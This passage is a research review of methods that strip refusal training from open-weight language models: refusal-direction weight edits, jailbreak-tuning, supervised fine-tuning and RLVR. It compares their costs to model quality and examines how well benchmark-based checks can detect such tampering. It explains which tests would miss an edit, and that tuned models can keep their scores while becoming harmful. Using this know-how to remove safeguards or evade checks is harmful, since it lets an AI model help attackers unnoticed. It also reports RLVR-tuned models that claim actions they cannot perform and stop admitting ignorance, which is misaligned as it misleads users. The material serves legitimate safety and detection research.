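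An edited model cannot represent r in its residual stream, so the remaining refusals must have another cause. The system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models, even when the researchers gave two of them Llama-2's prompt, so how far refusal depends on one direction varies between model families. A checker who tested the edited Llama-2 70B with its usual system prompt would see it refuse about 95% of harmful requests and could easily conclude that it had not been edited.

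Later research has questioned whether a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, cited in Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), propose that refusal occupies a cone spanning several dimensions. Such a cone contains every positive mixture of a few basic directions, so many choices of r could each control refusal to some extent. Young also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately and that jailbreaks can suppress refusal while leaving the representation of harm in place.

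That separation may explain why r is hard to interpret. The models refused the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues used and answered the harmless ones, so an average difference between the two sets could easily mix a signal for harm with a signal for refusal. The existence of several directions doesn't contradict the original experiments, though, since removing one of them could be enough to stop most refusals.

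Refusal is more complicated in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In an ordinary chat model, refusal has to be determined by the time the answer begins, but in a reasoning model this can happen at any point in the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models with between 7 and 20 billion weights, computing one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning text. In all four models the two directions had little in common, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

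Removing either direction made the models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, average StrongREJECT scores after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Both extremes came from one model, a small Llama trained on another model's reasoning. It scored 0.89 when the direction taken from its reasoning text was removed and 0.29 when the direction taken from the end of the prompt was removed.

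### When the direction also carries ordinary processing

The reasoning models lost much more quality than the models in the 2024 experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave them three demanding tests without harmful content: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, and difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value. The researchers think this is because the refusal direction partly overlaps with directions the models use for general reasoning.

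Another, more visible failure was that some runs did not finish within the length limit. Without any edit, this happened in 2.4% of runs of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Removing the direction taken from the end of the prompt raised the rate to 39.9%, and some of the reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. When the researchers instead removed the direction taken from the reasoning text, the rate was only 4.1%.

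Overlap is a plausible cause of these losses, but there are others. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose where to extract each direction mainly by how well removing it suppressed refusals, as long as most answers stayed complete and coherent. They did not describe a screen like the 2024 one for changes to harmless answers, so their directions may have been broader. The tests also differ. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, which gives a slight disturbance more chances to cause an error. The competition mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a few answers that go wrong by chance can noticeably change the score.

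In Young's comparison of several versions of the edit, the effect on the GSM8K score varied greatly even within one model. On Yi-1.5-9B, one version raised the score from 70.89% to 72.40%, a gain of 1.51 points. Another lowered it to 52.08%, a loss of 18.81 points, or 26.5% of the original score. These were the largest gain and the largest loss in the comparison. A third version left the score almost unchanged at 70.51%.

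Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be noise, but the fall could not. Young suggests that the parts of the model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that handle refusal. But two of the three versions removed refusals from the same model without damaging its arithmetic, so even if the parts overlap, the loss is not inevitable. The third version probably removed something that the other two left in place. The original model matters as well, since all three versions changed the GSM8K score by less than a point on Mistral-7B.

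Scores on the other benchmarks barely fell. The version of Yi-1.5-9B whose GSM8K score dropped by more than a quarter lost only 1.56 points on MMLU, so a checker who ran only MMLU would have seen very little wrong with the model. This fits the earlier expectation that accuracy falls on multi-step problems before it falls on multiple-choice questions.

Young also applied one version of the edit to eight models and measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of their answers to harmless prompts. For six of the models, the divergence was between 0.04 and 0.32, and the edited models refused between 2 and 25 of 100 harmful requests. The edit changed the other two models' predictions more, with divergences above 1.6, and removed fewer refusals, as they still refused 42 and 54 of the requests. This may be because their refusals depend on more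 directions, or on directions that also affect other behavior, but Young did not test this.

These results need some caution because each edited model comes from a single run, and only three models had benchmark scores from before the edit. Young counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which also counts answers that comply but include a disclaimer. The comparison is good evidence that an edit can reduce a model's quality, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens.

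### Changes in how a model describes itself

A narrow edit can alter behaviour that the usual benchmarks don't measure. Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should accept. Its choices matched the original model's, but its reasons no longer made sense. It wrote that it would turn down a request about making a weapon because this was a factual question and not a creative one. The model still described a policy it no longer followed, so asking a model what it refuses is a poor way to detect an edit.

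*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a larger change, in what models say about their own internal states. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The unmodified Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, these rates rose to 63.8% and 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both reported the injection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, showed similar changes.

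The researchers had suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which hides an ability they already have. Two further results support this. Training the models to affirm internal states also increased correct reports. And the internal features that normally suppress a "yes" responded to injections much as they had before the edit, so the edit had not created a new detection mechanism. The rise in false reports suggests that part of the effect is a greater readiness to say yes, but that part is small compared with the increase in correct reports.

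The experiment is highly artificial, and another language model judged the answers. The researchers warn that the result may not extend to other kinds of self-report, and they do not treat it as evidence of consciousness. The experiment does show that r affects answers to questions unrelated to harm.

The same experiment also showed a weakness in the edited model. The unmodified Gemma3-27B did best when the researchers injected concepts at a strength of 4, but they made the comparison at a strength of 2 because the edited model began to lose coherence at higher strengths. Ordinary benchmarks do not disturb a model's activations this way, so a model could lose some tolerance for such disturbances without any change in its scores.

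## What the measurements show about quality after safety removal

Halloran, and separately Kabir and Tiganj, removed refusals from the same models in different ways and ran the same benchmarks on every version. In both comparisons, supervised fine-tuning damaged quality far more than the weight edit did. But two other groups fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests and found little loss on the one benchmark they relied on. The damage may therefore depend more on how the fine-tuning is done than on fine-tuning itself.

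### Jailbreak-tuning and the edit on six models

Halloran started with three chat models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and three reasoning models of the same sizes. Halloran altered one copy of each by jailbreak-tuning and another by weight orthogonalization, then ran seven benchmarks of ordinary ability on the six originals and 12 altered copies. The benchmarks were MMLU, IFEval and five multiple-choice tests. Of those five, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge cover school science, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which of two nouns a sentence refers back to.

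Halloran averaged each altered model's relative losses on the seven benchmarks. Across the six models, the average loss was 13.4% after jailbreak-tuning and 2.2% after the weight edit. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores appear below with its results on the two tests of invented or false content.

| Benchmark | Original | Jailbreak-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.1 | 71.5 | 82.4 |
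| ARC-Challenge | 53.7 | 43.2 | 53.7 |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 | 70.9 | 79.5 |
| PIQA | 80.1 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| Winogrande | 74.0 | 64.9 | 73.6 |
| MMLU | 68.3 | 58.1 | 68.2 |
| IFEval | 79.9 | 30.9 | 80.3 |
| TofuEval (errors, lower is better) | 54.7 | 96.7 | 43.3 |
| TruthfulQA (errors, lower is better) | 53.8 | 64.0 | 56.6 |

The edited model's first seven scores are all within 0.4 points of the original's, so someone who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect the edit. The jailbreak-tuned model does worse on every test in the table, and the share of IFEval conditions it meets fell from about 80% to about 30%.

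IFEval, one of the seven benchmarks, accounts for over 40% of the jailbreak-tuned Llama's average loss. Across all six models, jailbreak-tuning lowered IFEval scores by about 42% of their original value and scores on the other six benchmarks by about 9%. A study of the same models that used only multiple-choice tests would have reported a much smaller loss.

TofuEval showed the largest change in points. In this test, the model summarizes each of 50 city council meeting transcripts three times, on a different topic each time. Another language model, GPT-4o, then judges whether each summary agrees with the transcript. After jailbreak-tuning, the share of faulty summaries rose by an average of 41.2 points. After the edit, it fell by 1.7 points, which is too little to count as an improvement on a test with 150 tasks. Results varied by model, with the edited version doing better than the original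 in three cases, worse in two and the same in one.

TruthfulQA is the only test on which every model did worse after the edit. The error rate rose by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 8.9 after jailbreak-tuning. This matches the drop in TruthfulQA scores that Arditi and colleagues found, which may partly reflect the change in refusals itself.

These results mostly fit the expectation that fine-tuning damages instruction following and long answers before it damages multiple-choice knowledge. But MMLU scores also fell in all six jailbreak-tuned models, by 4.6 to 10.8 points, whereas the weight edit lowered the three chat models' scores by at most 0.2 points. Even a checker who ran only MMLU would have had some chance of noticing Halloran's tuned models.

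### The reasoning models are less clear-cut

| Model | Average loss after jailbreak-tuning | Average loss after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 14.9% | 5.5% |

After the weight edit, the chat models lost an average of 0.3% and the reasoning models lost 4.0%. Jailbreak-tuning usually lowered quality more than the edit did, but with the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the edited copy lost about twice as much as the jailbreak-tuned one. The edited copy dropped 8.9 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on MMLU, while the tuned copy gained slightly on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

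The edited model lost some of its ordinary ability but still declined about 70% of harmful requests, so the edit also did a poor job of removing refusals. Young had found a similar combination in two models, also without establishing the cause.

The 2.8% also calls for caution because the unmodified reasoning model scored only 38.0 on IFEval, while its chat counterpart scored 86.8. The low score may reflect some other problem, such as reasoning that ran on and left no proper answer. Jailbreak-tuning lowered IFEval by 27 to 49 points in the other five models but by only 0.6 points in this one. Without that near-zero entry, this model's average loss would have been closer to the others'.

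The edited reasoning models also lost quality on different tests than jailbreak-tuned models do. The edited Qwen2.5-14B lost 8.9 points on ARC-Easy and 7.1 on ARC-Challenge but gained 3.0 on IFEval. All three edited reasoning models scored slightly higher on IFEval than the originals. IFEval is the benchmark most affected by jailbreak-tuning, but a checker relying on it would have missed all three edits. The simple science questions in ARC-Easy would have revealed two of them.

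### The less damaged models were more useful for misuse

Halloran also measured how well the altered models could help an attacker. In one test, each altered model wrote jailbreak prompts for 200 harmful goals and tried them on two target models. The edited models succeeded more often than the jailbreak-tuned ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In a second test, of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, the edited version scored higher for all six models, although some margins were tiny (98.0% against 97.8% for the chat version of Qwen3-4B).

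In half of the comparisons in both tests, jailbreak-tuning made a model less useful to an attacker than it had been with its refusals intact. A model that has trouble following instructions will also have trouble following an attacker's. This makes the quality-loss test less useful, because the altered models it would catch most easily are the ones least able to help with a crime.

### Three routes compared at similar harmfulness

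Halloran's two routes did not remove refusals to the same extent, which makes the losses harder to compare. *Behind Harmful Compliance*, a retitled revision of Kabir and Tiganj's *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, deals with this by comparing model versions that all scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmful compliance. The study covers Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and adds a third route, RLVR, with another language model as the grader.

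HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Higher scores are better on every measure in the table, including TruthfulQA.

| Version | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 68.9 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 45.5 | 62.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 24.9 | 74.6 | 71.3 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 44.7 |
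| Qwen, RLVR | 66.8 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 60.0 | 75.9 |
| Qwen, edited | 69.5 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 45.2 | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama, original | 60.3 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, supervised | 23.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 32.5 | 41.4 | 38.0 |
| Llama, RLVR | 60.9 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 48.6 | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama, edited | 60.9 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 62.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers ruined the Llama model's mathematics and programming. Its score of zero on HumanEval suggests that it had stopped producing working code altogether. Qwen kept most of its ability in both subjects after the same fine-tuning, but lost almost two thirds of its IFEval score. Its ARC-Easy score, which the table leaves out, rose from 55.4 to 58.5, so a checker who used only that benchmark could have concluded that the model had improved.

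The edit and RLVR left instruction following, mathematics and programming close to the original in both models. But RLVR lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score by 10 points and its BBQ score by 15 (a relative loss of 23%). The edit lowered the same scores by 4.2 and 2.0 points. A change can therefore preserve all the skills people usually test and still alter how a model handles misconceptions and stereotypes.

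Some of these scores depend heavily on how the researchers ran the tests. In the paper's first version, from April 2026, the original Llama model scored 84.6 on GSM8K, compared with 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 81.5 after RLVR and 84.2 after the edit. The revised version shows the same pattern for Llama but not for Qwen. Qwen's score fell from 71.3 to 9.1 after fine-tuning in the first version, but by only 9.2 points in the revised one. The original Qwen model is a fixed public release, yet its score rose by 12.5 points between versions, so the testing procedure must have changed. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model also changed.

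The two studies also report different IFEval scores for the original Llama-3.1-8B, 79.9 in Halloran and 60.3 in Kabir and Tiganj, though both used the same popular testing software. That difference is larger than most of the losses in this section. A checker who compares a suspect model's score with a published score for the original could easily flag an unaltered model or pass a badly damaged one. The revised tables also contain no MMLU score, so the studies cannot be compared on that benchmark.

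Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge several limits of their study. They trained each version only once. RLVR reached nearly full compliance quickly, so they had to choose when to stop the supervised training. Stopping early produced a model that complied noticeably less, while continuing until it nearly matched RLVR caused more damage. The two kinds of training also differed in other ways, and Kabir and Tiganj accept that some of the extra loss of quality may come from these differences rather than from imitating harmful answers.

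### Losses that the usual benchmarks leave out

The RLVR models almost always answered questions about nonexistent things as if those things were real, a fault that would not show up in the scores above. In Kabir and Tiganj's tests, the original Llama did this 16.0% of the time, the edited one 12.5%, the RLVR version 97.0% and the supervised version 98.3%. The original Qwen did it 60.8% of the time, and RLVR raised this to 98.8%. The RLVR models also claimed to have done things that a language model cannot do without the necessary tools.

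The RLVR models kept their knowledge but no longer tended to say when they didn't know an answer, likely because the grader rewarded compliance whether or not the answer was true. MMLU and GSM8K can't detect this change because all their questions have answers.

A checker could use this rate as an easy, harmless test for RLVR, but a little further training can lower it. The researchers rewarded the two models for admitting when they could not do something, and the rate fell to 2.0% for Llama, below the original model's, and to 78.8% for Qwen. Harmful compliance and general ability stayed mostly the same. A normal result on such a test is therefore no evidence that the safety training is intact.

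Kabir and Tiganj also checked the quality of the models' harmful answers by combining a standard set of harmful requests with a test that screens out invented content. The three Llama versions all had near-maximum compliance scores, but they differed more on this check.

| Llama version | Complied | Complied with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Supervised | 46.0% | 30.9% |
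| RLVR | 80.7% | 66.4% |
| Edited | 77.6% | 60.0% |

The fine-tuned Llama gave valid harmful answers about half as often as the edited one, which agrees with Halloran's finding that damaged models make poor assistants for attackers. This gap also weakens the claim that the study compares equally harmful models, at least for Llama. The three Qwen versions gave valid harmful answers to between 53.8% and 56.2% of requests, so the supervised version was not noticeably less dangerous on this test despite its large loss on IFEval.

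### Whether the training recipe caused the damage

Halloran's experiment tested only one fine-tuning recipe, so it cannot establish that fine-tuning damages models and editing does not. Passages from books made up 98% of the training examples, and training ran through the whole set several times. The models lost the most quality in instruction following and summarizing, the skills that training on book passages should damage first, so the harmful examples may have contributed little to the loss.

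To separate the effect of safety removal from the effect of training on novels, someone would have to train the same models on the book passages alone, keep everything else the same, and run the same benchmarks. If the scores fell just as far, the loss would be evidence only about training a chatbot on novels, not about safety removal. Halloran reports no such run. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, did train Llama-3.1-8B on harmless text alone, but they measured only how harmful the model became, not its benchmark scores.

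Halloran's last experiment offers some indirect evidence. Halloran fine-tuned the edited models on OpenHermes, a collection of 243,000 ordinary instructions with good answers, to see whether this would make them safer. Refusals returned at least partly in all the models. Halloran reports a recovery of 40.5% to 69.8% for the chat models, and the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B refused more than it had before the edit. General ability and hallucination rates changed little.

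The models also became worse at writing jailbreak prompts. Halloran gives the average fall in attack success as 37.5% in the introduction but as 45.3%, relative to the edited models, in the section on the experiment, and does not reconcile the two figures. Help with cyberattacks fell in half of the models and rose in the other half, so the repair was incomplete whichever figure is correct.

It is surprising that harmless examples restored refusals, because refusals weakened when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned intact models on ordinary instructions. Further training can undo an edit by changing the weights so that they write along the refusal direction again, but this does not explain why training on ordinary instructions would change them that way. The two studies used different starting models and data, and either difference could matter.

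The repair fine-tuning did little damage to quality, so fine-tuning in itself cannot be the whole reason Halloran's jailbreak-tuned models did so badly. The comparison is loose, because the repair used less intensive training and its examples consisted of instructions and good answers, which help keep an IFEval score up. It suggests that something about how those jailbreak-tuned models were trained contributed to their poor results, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

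The results from Kabir and Tiganj show that filler is not always the cause. Their supervised models learned from 64 harmful requests with compliant answers and no book passages, and the Llama model still collapsed. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since the examples were so few and the training was enough to reach nearly full compliance. At least two different recipes can therefore ruin the same 8-billion-weight model, one using a large amount of irrelevant text and the other using very little text.

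### Jailbreak-tuned models that kept their MMLU scores

Murphy and colleagues belong to the group that developed jailbreak-tuning, and Halloran followed a procedure from their earlier work. For OpenAI's models, they mixed the harmful examples with passages from the same book collection. They then tested four of these models on MMLU: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. Three scored about the same as before. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of harmful fine-tuning they tried, including kinds without a jailbreak in the examples.

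Book passages used as filler therefore do not always cause a measurable loss on MMLU. OpenAI's models are probably much larger than Halloran's, and OpenAI runs the training on its own systems, so either the model or the training process could explain the difference. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-4o mini kept its score and GPT-4.1 mini did not.

Murphy and colleagues used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. For a model that answers 80% correctly, a test of that size has a margin of error of about three points either way. A fall of ten points, like the one in Halloran's Llama model, would have been clear, but a fall of two or three would not. They also had another model pick out the intended letter from each answer, so that untidy formatting didn't count as an error. This is a sensible way to measure knowledge, but it hides any decline in following instructions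 about format.

Murphy and colleagues measured ordinary ability only with MMLU. They call a model altered in this way the original's "evil twin", equally capable and usable for any malicious purpose. One multiple-choice test is weak evidence of equal capability, since Halloran's tuned models lost several times more on IFEval than on MMLU. Murphy and colleagues also note that MMLU does not directly assess harmful capabilities. Still, a checker who relied on MMLU would have missed three of the four models.

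### Searching for alterations that keep quality

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the loss of quality and looked for the most harmful model that stayed within it, whereas Halloran applied one recipe and measured the loss. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, which did not include the weight edit. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them with harmless data, and the ninth disturbed the model's internal representations while it ran.

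For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 versions of the training. Hossain and colleagues kept the version with the highest StrongREJECT score (maximum 1) among those that lost no more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 within this limit. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering or jailbreaks. Jailbreak-tuning with prompts that exploit the model's tendency to be helpful was the most effective attack for 14 of the models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with an adapter. A smaller trial with two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

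When the researchers removed the limit on quality loss, the search chose whatever gave the highest StrongREJECT score, and Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score dropped from 59% to 18%. The same general method, applied to the same model with the same harmful aim, can therefore cause a loss of over two thirds or less than a tenth. This is the most direct evidence that the damage in other studies came from the particular recipes they used. There was still a trade-off for some models, as allowing a 20% loss instead of 10% made the smaller Qwen3 models noticeably more harmful.

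One weakness of the result is that the measurement is imprecise. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so for a model that starts at 45% accuracy, a 10% relative loss means about 25 more wrong answers, and chance alone can shift a score by around ten. A search that picks the most harmful of 40 candidates will sometimes pick one that stayed within the limit by luck, so the true losses are probably somewhat larger than the reported ones.

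The limit also applied only to MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues justify this by noting that when MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases. But they selected models whose MMLU-Pro scores did not fall that much, and those models could still have lost quality elsewhere. Halloran's jailbreak-tuned chat version of Qwen3-4B lost 37% of its IFEval score but only 6.8% of its MMLU score, which would have been within the limit had the limit applied to MMLU. Some of the selected models could have similar losses that nobody measured.

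Even so, the study shows that a checker can't count on fine-tuning to lower a knowledge score. It doesn't show how often people who remove safety training avoid a loss. A hobbyist might not bother with an automatic search through 40 attempts for one model, but anyone who alters models regularly could easily run one.

Training a model to resist tampering can also lower its quality, which makes lost quality a less reliable sign of safety removal. One model hardened with a method called TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone had tampered with it, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. In 22% of its answers it wrote out an option without giving the letter, which the scoring program counted as wrong. A more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%, so most of the loss was real. When the researchers themselves applied two other protective methods to Llama models, MMLU-Pro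 scores fell from around 40% to below 10%. These losses were larger than those from most of the attempts to make a model harmful.

### What decides the size of the loss

Each method of removing refusals has produced a wide range of quality losses. Supervised fine-tuning left MMLU unchanged in some of OpenAI's models but destroyed a Llama model's ability to do arithmetic. The weight edit barely affected Halloran's chat models but substantially harmed some of the models tested by Young and by Yamaguchi and colleagues. RLVR caused almost no loss on Qwen but more on Llama. Since these ranges overlap, the method used to remove a model's refusals is only a rough guide to how much quality the model has lost.

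The size of the change in the model's ordinary behaviour is a better guide to lost quality. A benchmark of harmless questions can show a loss only if the model's answers to them change. This fits what Shenfeld and colleagues found in training unrelated to safety, where the shift in a model's predictions accounted for most of the variation in forgetting.

Refusals are a small and separate part of what a model does, so someone can change them completely and leave the rest nearly alone. Lost refusals were connected with lost quality in the early studies because the methods used there changed everything at once.

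People who alter models for use also have a reason to avoid heavy damage. Hossain and colleagues set their limit on the assumption that a realistic attacker wants a model that is capable as well as compliant. Halloran's jailbreak-tuned Llama got 29 of every 30 summaries wrong, and anyone who tried it would probably look for a better model. Heavily damaged models are therefore likely to be rarer among the altered models that people share and use than among those that researchers make with a single fixed recipe.

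## How well a quality-loss test works as a detector

A checker who uses lost quality to detect safety removal has to establish that the suspect model is worse than the reference model, then decide whether safety removal is the likely reason. Running more benchmark questions helps establish that the model is worse, but does almost nothing to show why.

### The uncertainty in a benchmark score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a model may happen to do well or badly on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a score p on n questions with right or wrong answers:

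standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, according to *Industrial-Instruction* (2026). The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.3% in Halloran's tests. If Halloran used the full set, the standard error is √(0.683 × 0.317 / 14,042), or about 0.39 points. The suspect's score has an error of its own, and the two combine:

standard error of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

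The standard error is 0.57 points for the jailbreak-tuned model, which scored 58.1%, and 0.56 points for the edited model, which scored 68.2%. The jailbreak-tuned model's score fell by 10.2 points, or about 18 standard errors, while the edited model's fell by 0.1 points, or about 0.2 standard errors.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in only 5% of comparisons between equally good models. The jailbreak-tuned model's difference is well above that threshold, and the edited model's is far below it. The edited model may still have lost some quality, since the 95% confidence interval for its change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.0. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that any test that finds no change should report how large a change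 it could have missed.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance₁ + variance₂) / δ²

Each variance is p(1 − p). For a fall of 0.1 percentage points, δ is 0.001, and the formula gives 7.85 × 0.433 / 0.000001, or about 3.4 million questions for each model. A checker who looks only for falls needs about a fifth fewer. Both numbers are around 200 times the size of MMLU.

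### Comparing the models question by question

These formulas are meant for scores from separate sets of questions, but here both models answer the same questions. A question that is hard for the original is usually hard for the altered copy too. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the questions where the two models' results differ.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Let b be the number of questions that only the reference model gets right, and c the number that only the suspect gets right. The fall in accuracy is (b − c) / n. If neither model is better, each of these b + c "flips" is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the standard error becomes:

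paired standard error = √( flip rate / n )

Halloran's tables contain only overall scores, so we have to assume how many answers flip between right and wrong when Llama is edited. If 2% flip, that is about 280 of MMLU's questions, and a fall of 0.1 points would mean that roughly 147 went from right to wrong and 133 from wrong to right. If flips in either direction were equally likely, 147 or more would go from right to wrong about 22% of the time, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 157,000 questions, which is far fewer than 3.4 million but still 11 times as many as MMLU has. If 10% of answers flip, the number rises to about 785,000.

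The table gives the smallest fall that a checker would detect 80% of the time, for a reference model that scores 68.3%.

| Questions | Comparing overall scores | Comparing question by question, with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval) | 14 points | 7 points |
| 560 (the MMLU-Pro sample in TAMPERBENCH) | 7.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 25,282 (the six benchmarks Kübler and colleagues ran) | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |

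Small benchmarks measure quality very coarsely. In Kabir and Tiganj's study, the edited Llama scored 66.5% on HumanEval and the original scored 68.3%, a difference of three programming tasks.

Repeating the test also helps when a model's answers vary from run to run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that this variation usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. For typical models on HumanEval, pairing lowers the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. For multiple-choice tests, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct letter, which removes the variation without repeating the test, but not every API provides these probabilities.

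Treating questions that share a passage or topic as independent is a common mistake, and it makes a test look more precise than it is. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so those questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that this mistake made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. TofuEval's 150 tasks include three from each meeting, so they probably give less information than 150 unrelated tasks would.

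### Answers that flip while the score stays the same

Many of a model's answers can change while its score stays stable. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their compressed versions on seven benchmarks. Six compression methods changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model being less sure of its wrong answers. When Llama-2 70B answered an MMLU question correctly, the probability of its first choice exceeded that of its second by 0.76 on average. When it was wrong, the average gap was only 0.43, so a slight disturbance was more likely to change the answer. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2%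 of its wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and the answers that become right offset many of the losses.

Counting flips can reveal an edit that changes hundreds of answers while leaving the MMLU score at 68.2%, but it works poorly as an alarm because answers also flip for other reasons. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of the answers flipped because of tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic. Different hardware or software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. An 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% of the answers with no loss of accuracy, so the 5% limit that Dutta and colleagues mention would have flagged it.

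The right limit also depends on the benchmark. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the same shift in a model's probabilities changed fewer choices on GSM8K than on ordinary text. These changed choices, or flips, mainly show that the suspect model differs from the reference, which a checker with both files can already learn by comparing their hashes.

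### Harmless changes that lower scores

Kübler and colleagues measured how several routine changes affected Llama-3.1-8B on their six benchmarks. The last row is for the base model.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Second run of the same model | +0.02 points | 1.3% |
| Older graphics chips | +0.14 points | 2.7% |
| 8-bit version | +0.04 points | 8.7% |
| Original weights, with intermediate results stored in 8 bits | −0.79 points | 9.0% |
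| 4-bit weights | −1.73 points | 12.6% |
| Pruning, which sets some weights to zero | −2.59 points | 21.0% |

The 4-bit version lost 4.1% of its original score, compared with an average of 2.2% for Halloran's weight edit, although on different benchmarks. The fall of 0.79 points is a bigger problem for the detector, because it came from a setting in the software that runs the model, with no change to the weights. A fall that large would occur by chance only about once in 60,000 tests.

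Faults in that software can do far more damage. A 4-bit version of the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues attribute the drop to a bug because the drop was much smaller when they ran the same file with different software.

Harmless fine-tuning can lower a model's quality about as much as jailbreak-tuning does. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained small models to report on their own internal states. Depending on the version of the training, an 8-billion-weight Llama model's MMLU score stayed at 69.6% or fell to as low as 61.8%. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on a hard test of instruction following from 50.1% to 21.3%, a relative loss of 57%. By comparison, Halloran's jailbreak-tuned Llama lost 61% on IFEval.

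The pattern of losses doesn't reveal the cause either. Jailbreak-tuning hurt instruction following much more than multiple-choice knowledge, but *InstructReplay* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three 4-billion-weight models that had been taught new facts. Their scores collapsed on benchmarks that require written answers but hardly moved on MMLU, which was scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed options and so required no writing. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives shorter answers as one reason for such a collapse. After harmless fine-tuning, a small Qwen model's answers on IFEval shrank from an average of 1,721 characters to 572.

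There is also no normal amount of harmless loss that a checker could subtract. *CapTrack* (2026) found that further training on legal material made models' answers less complete, with losses ranging from 0.9% for Qwen models to 18.5% for Gemma models. Merged models combine the weights of several others, so no single original is the right one to compare them with.

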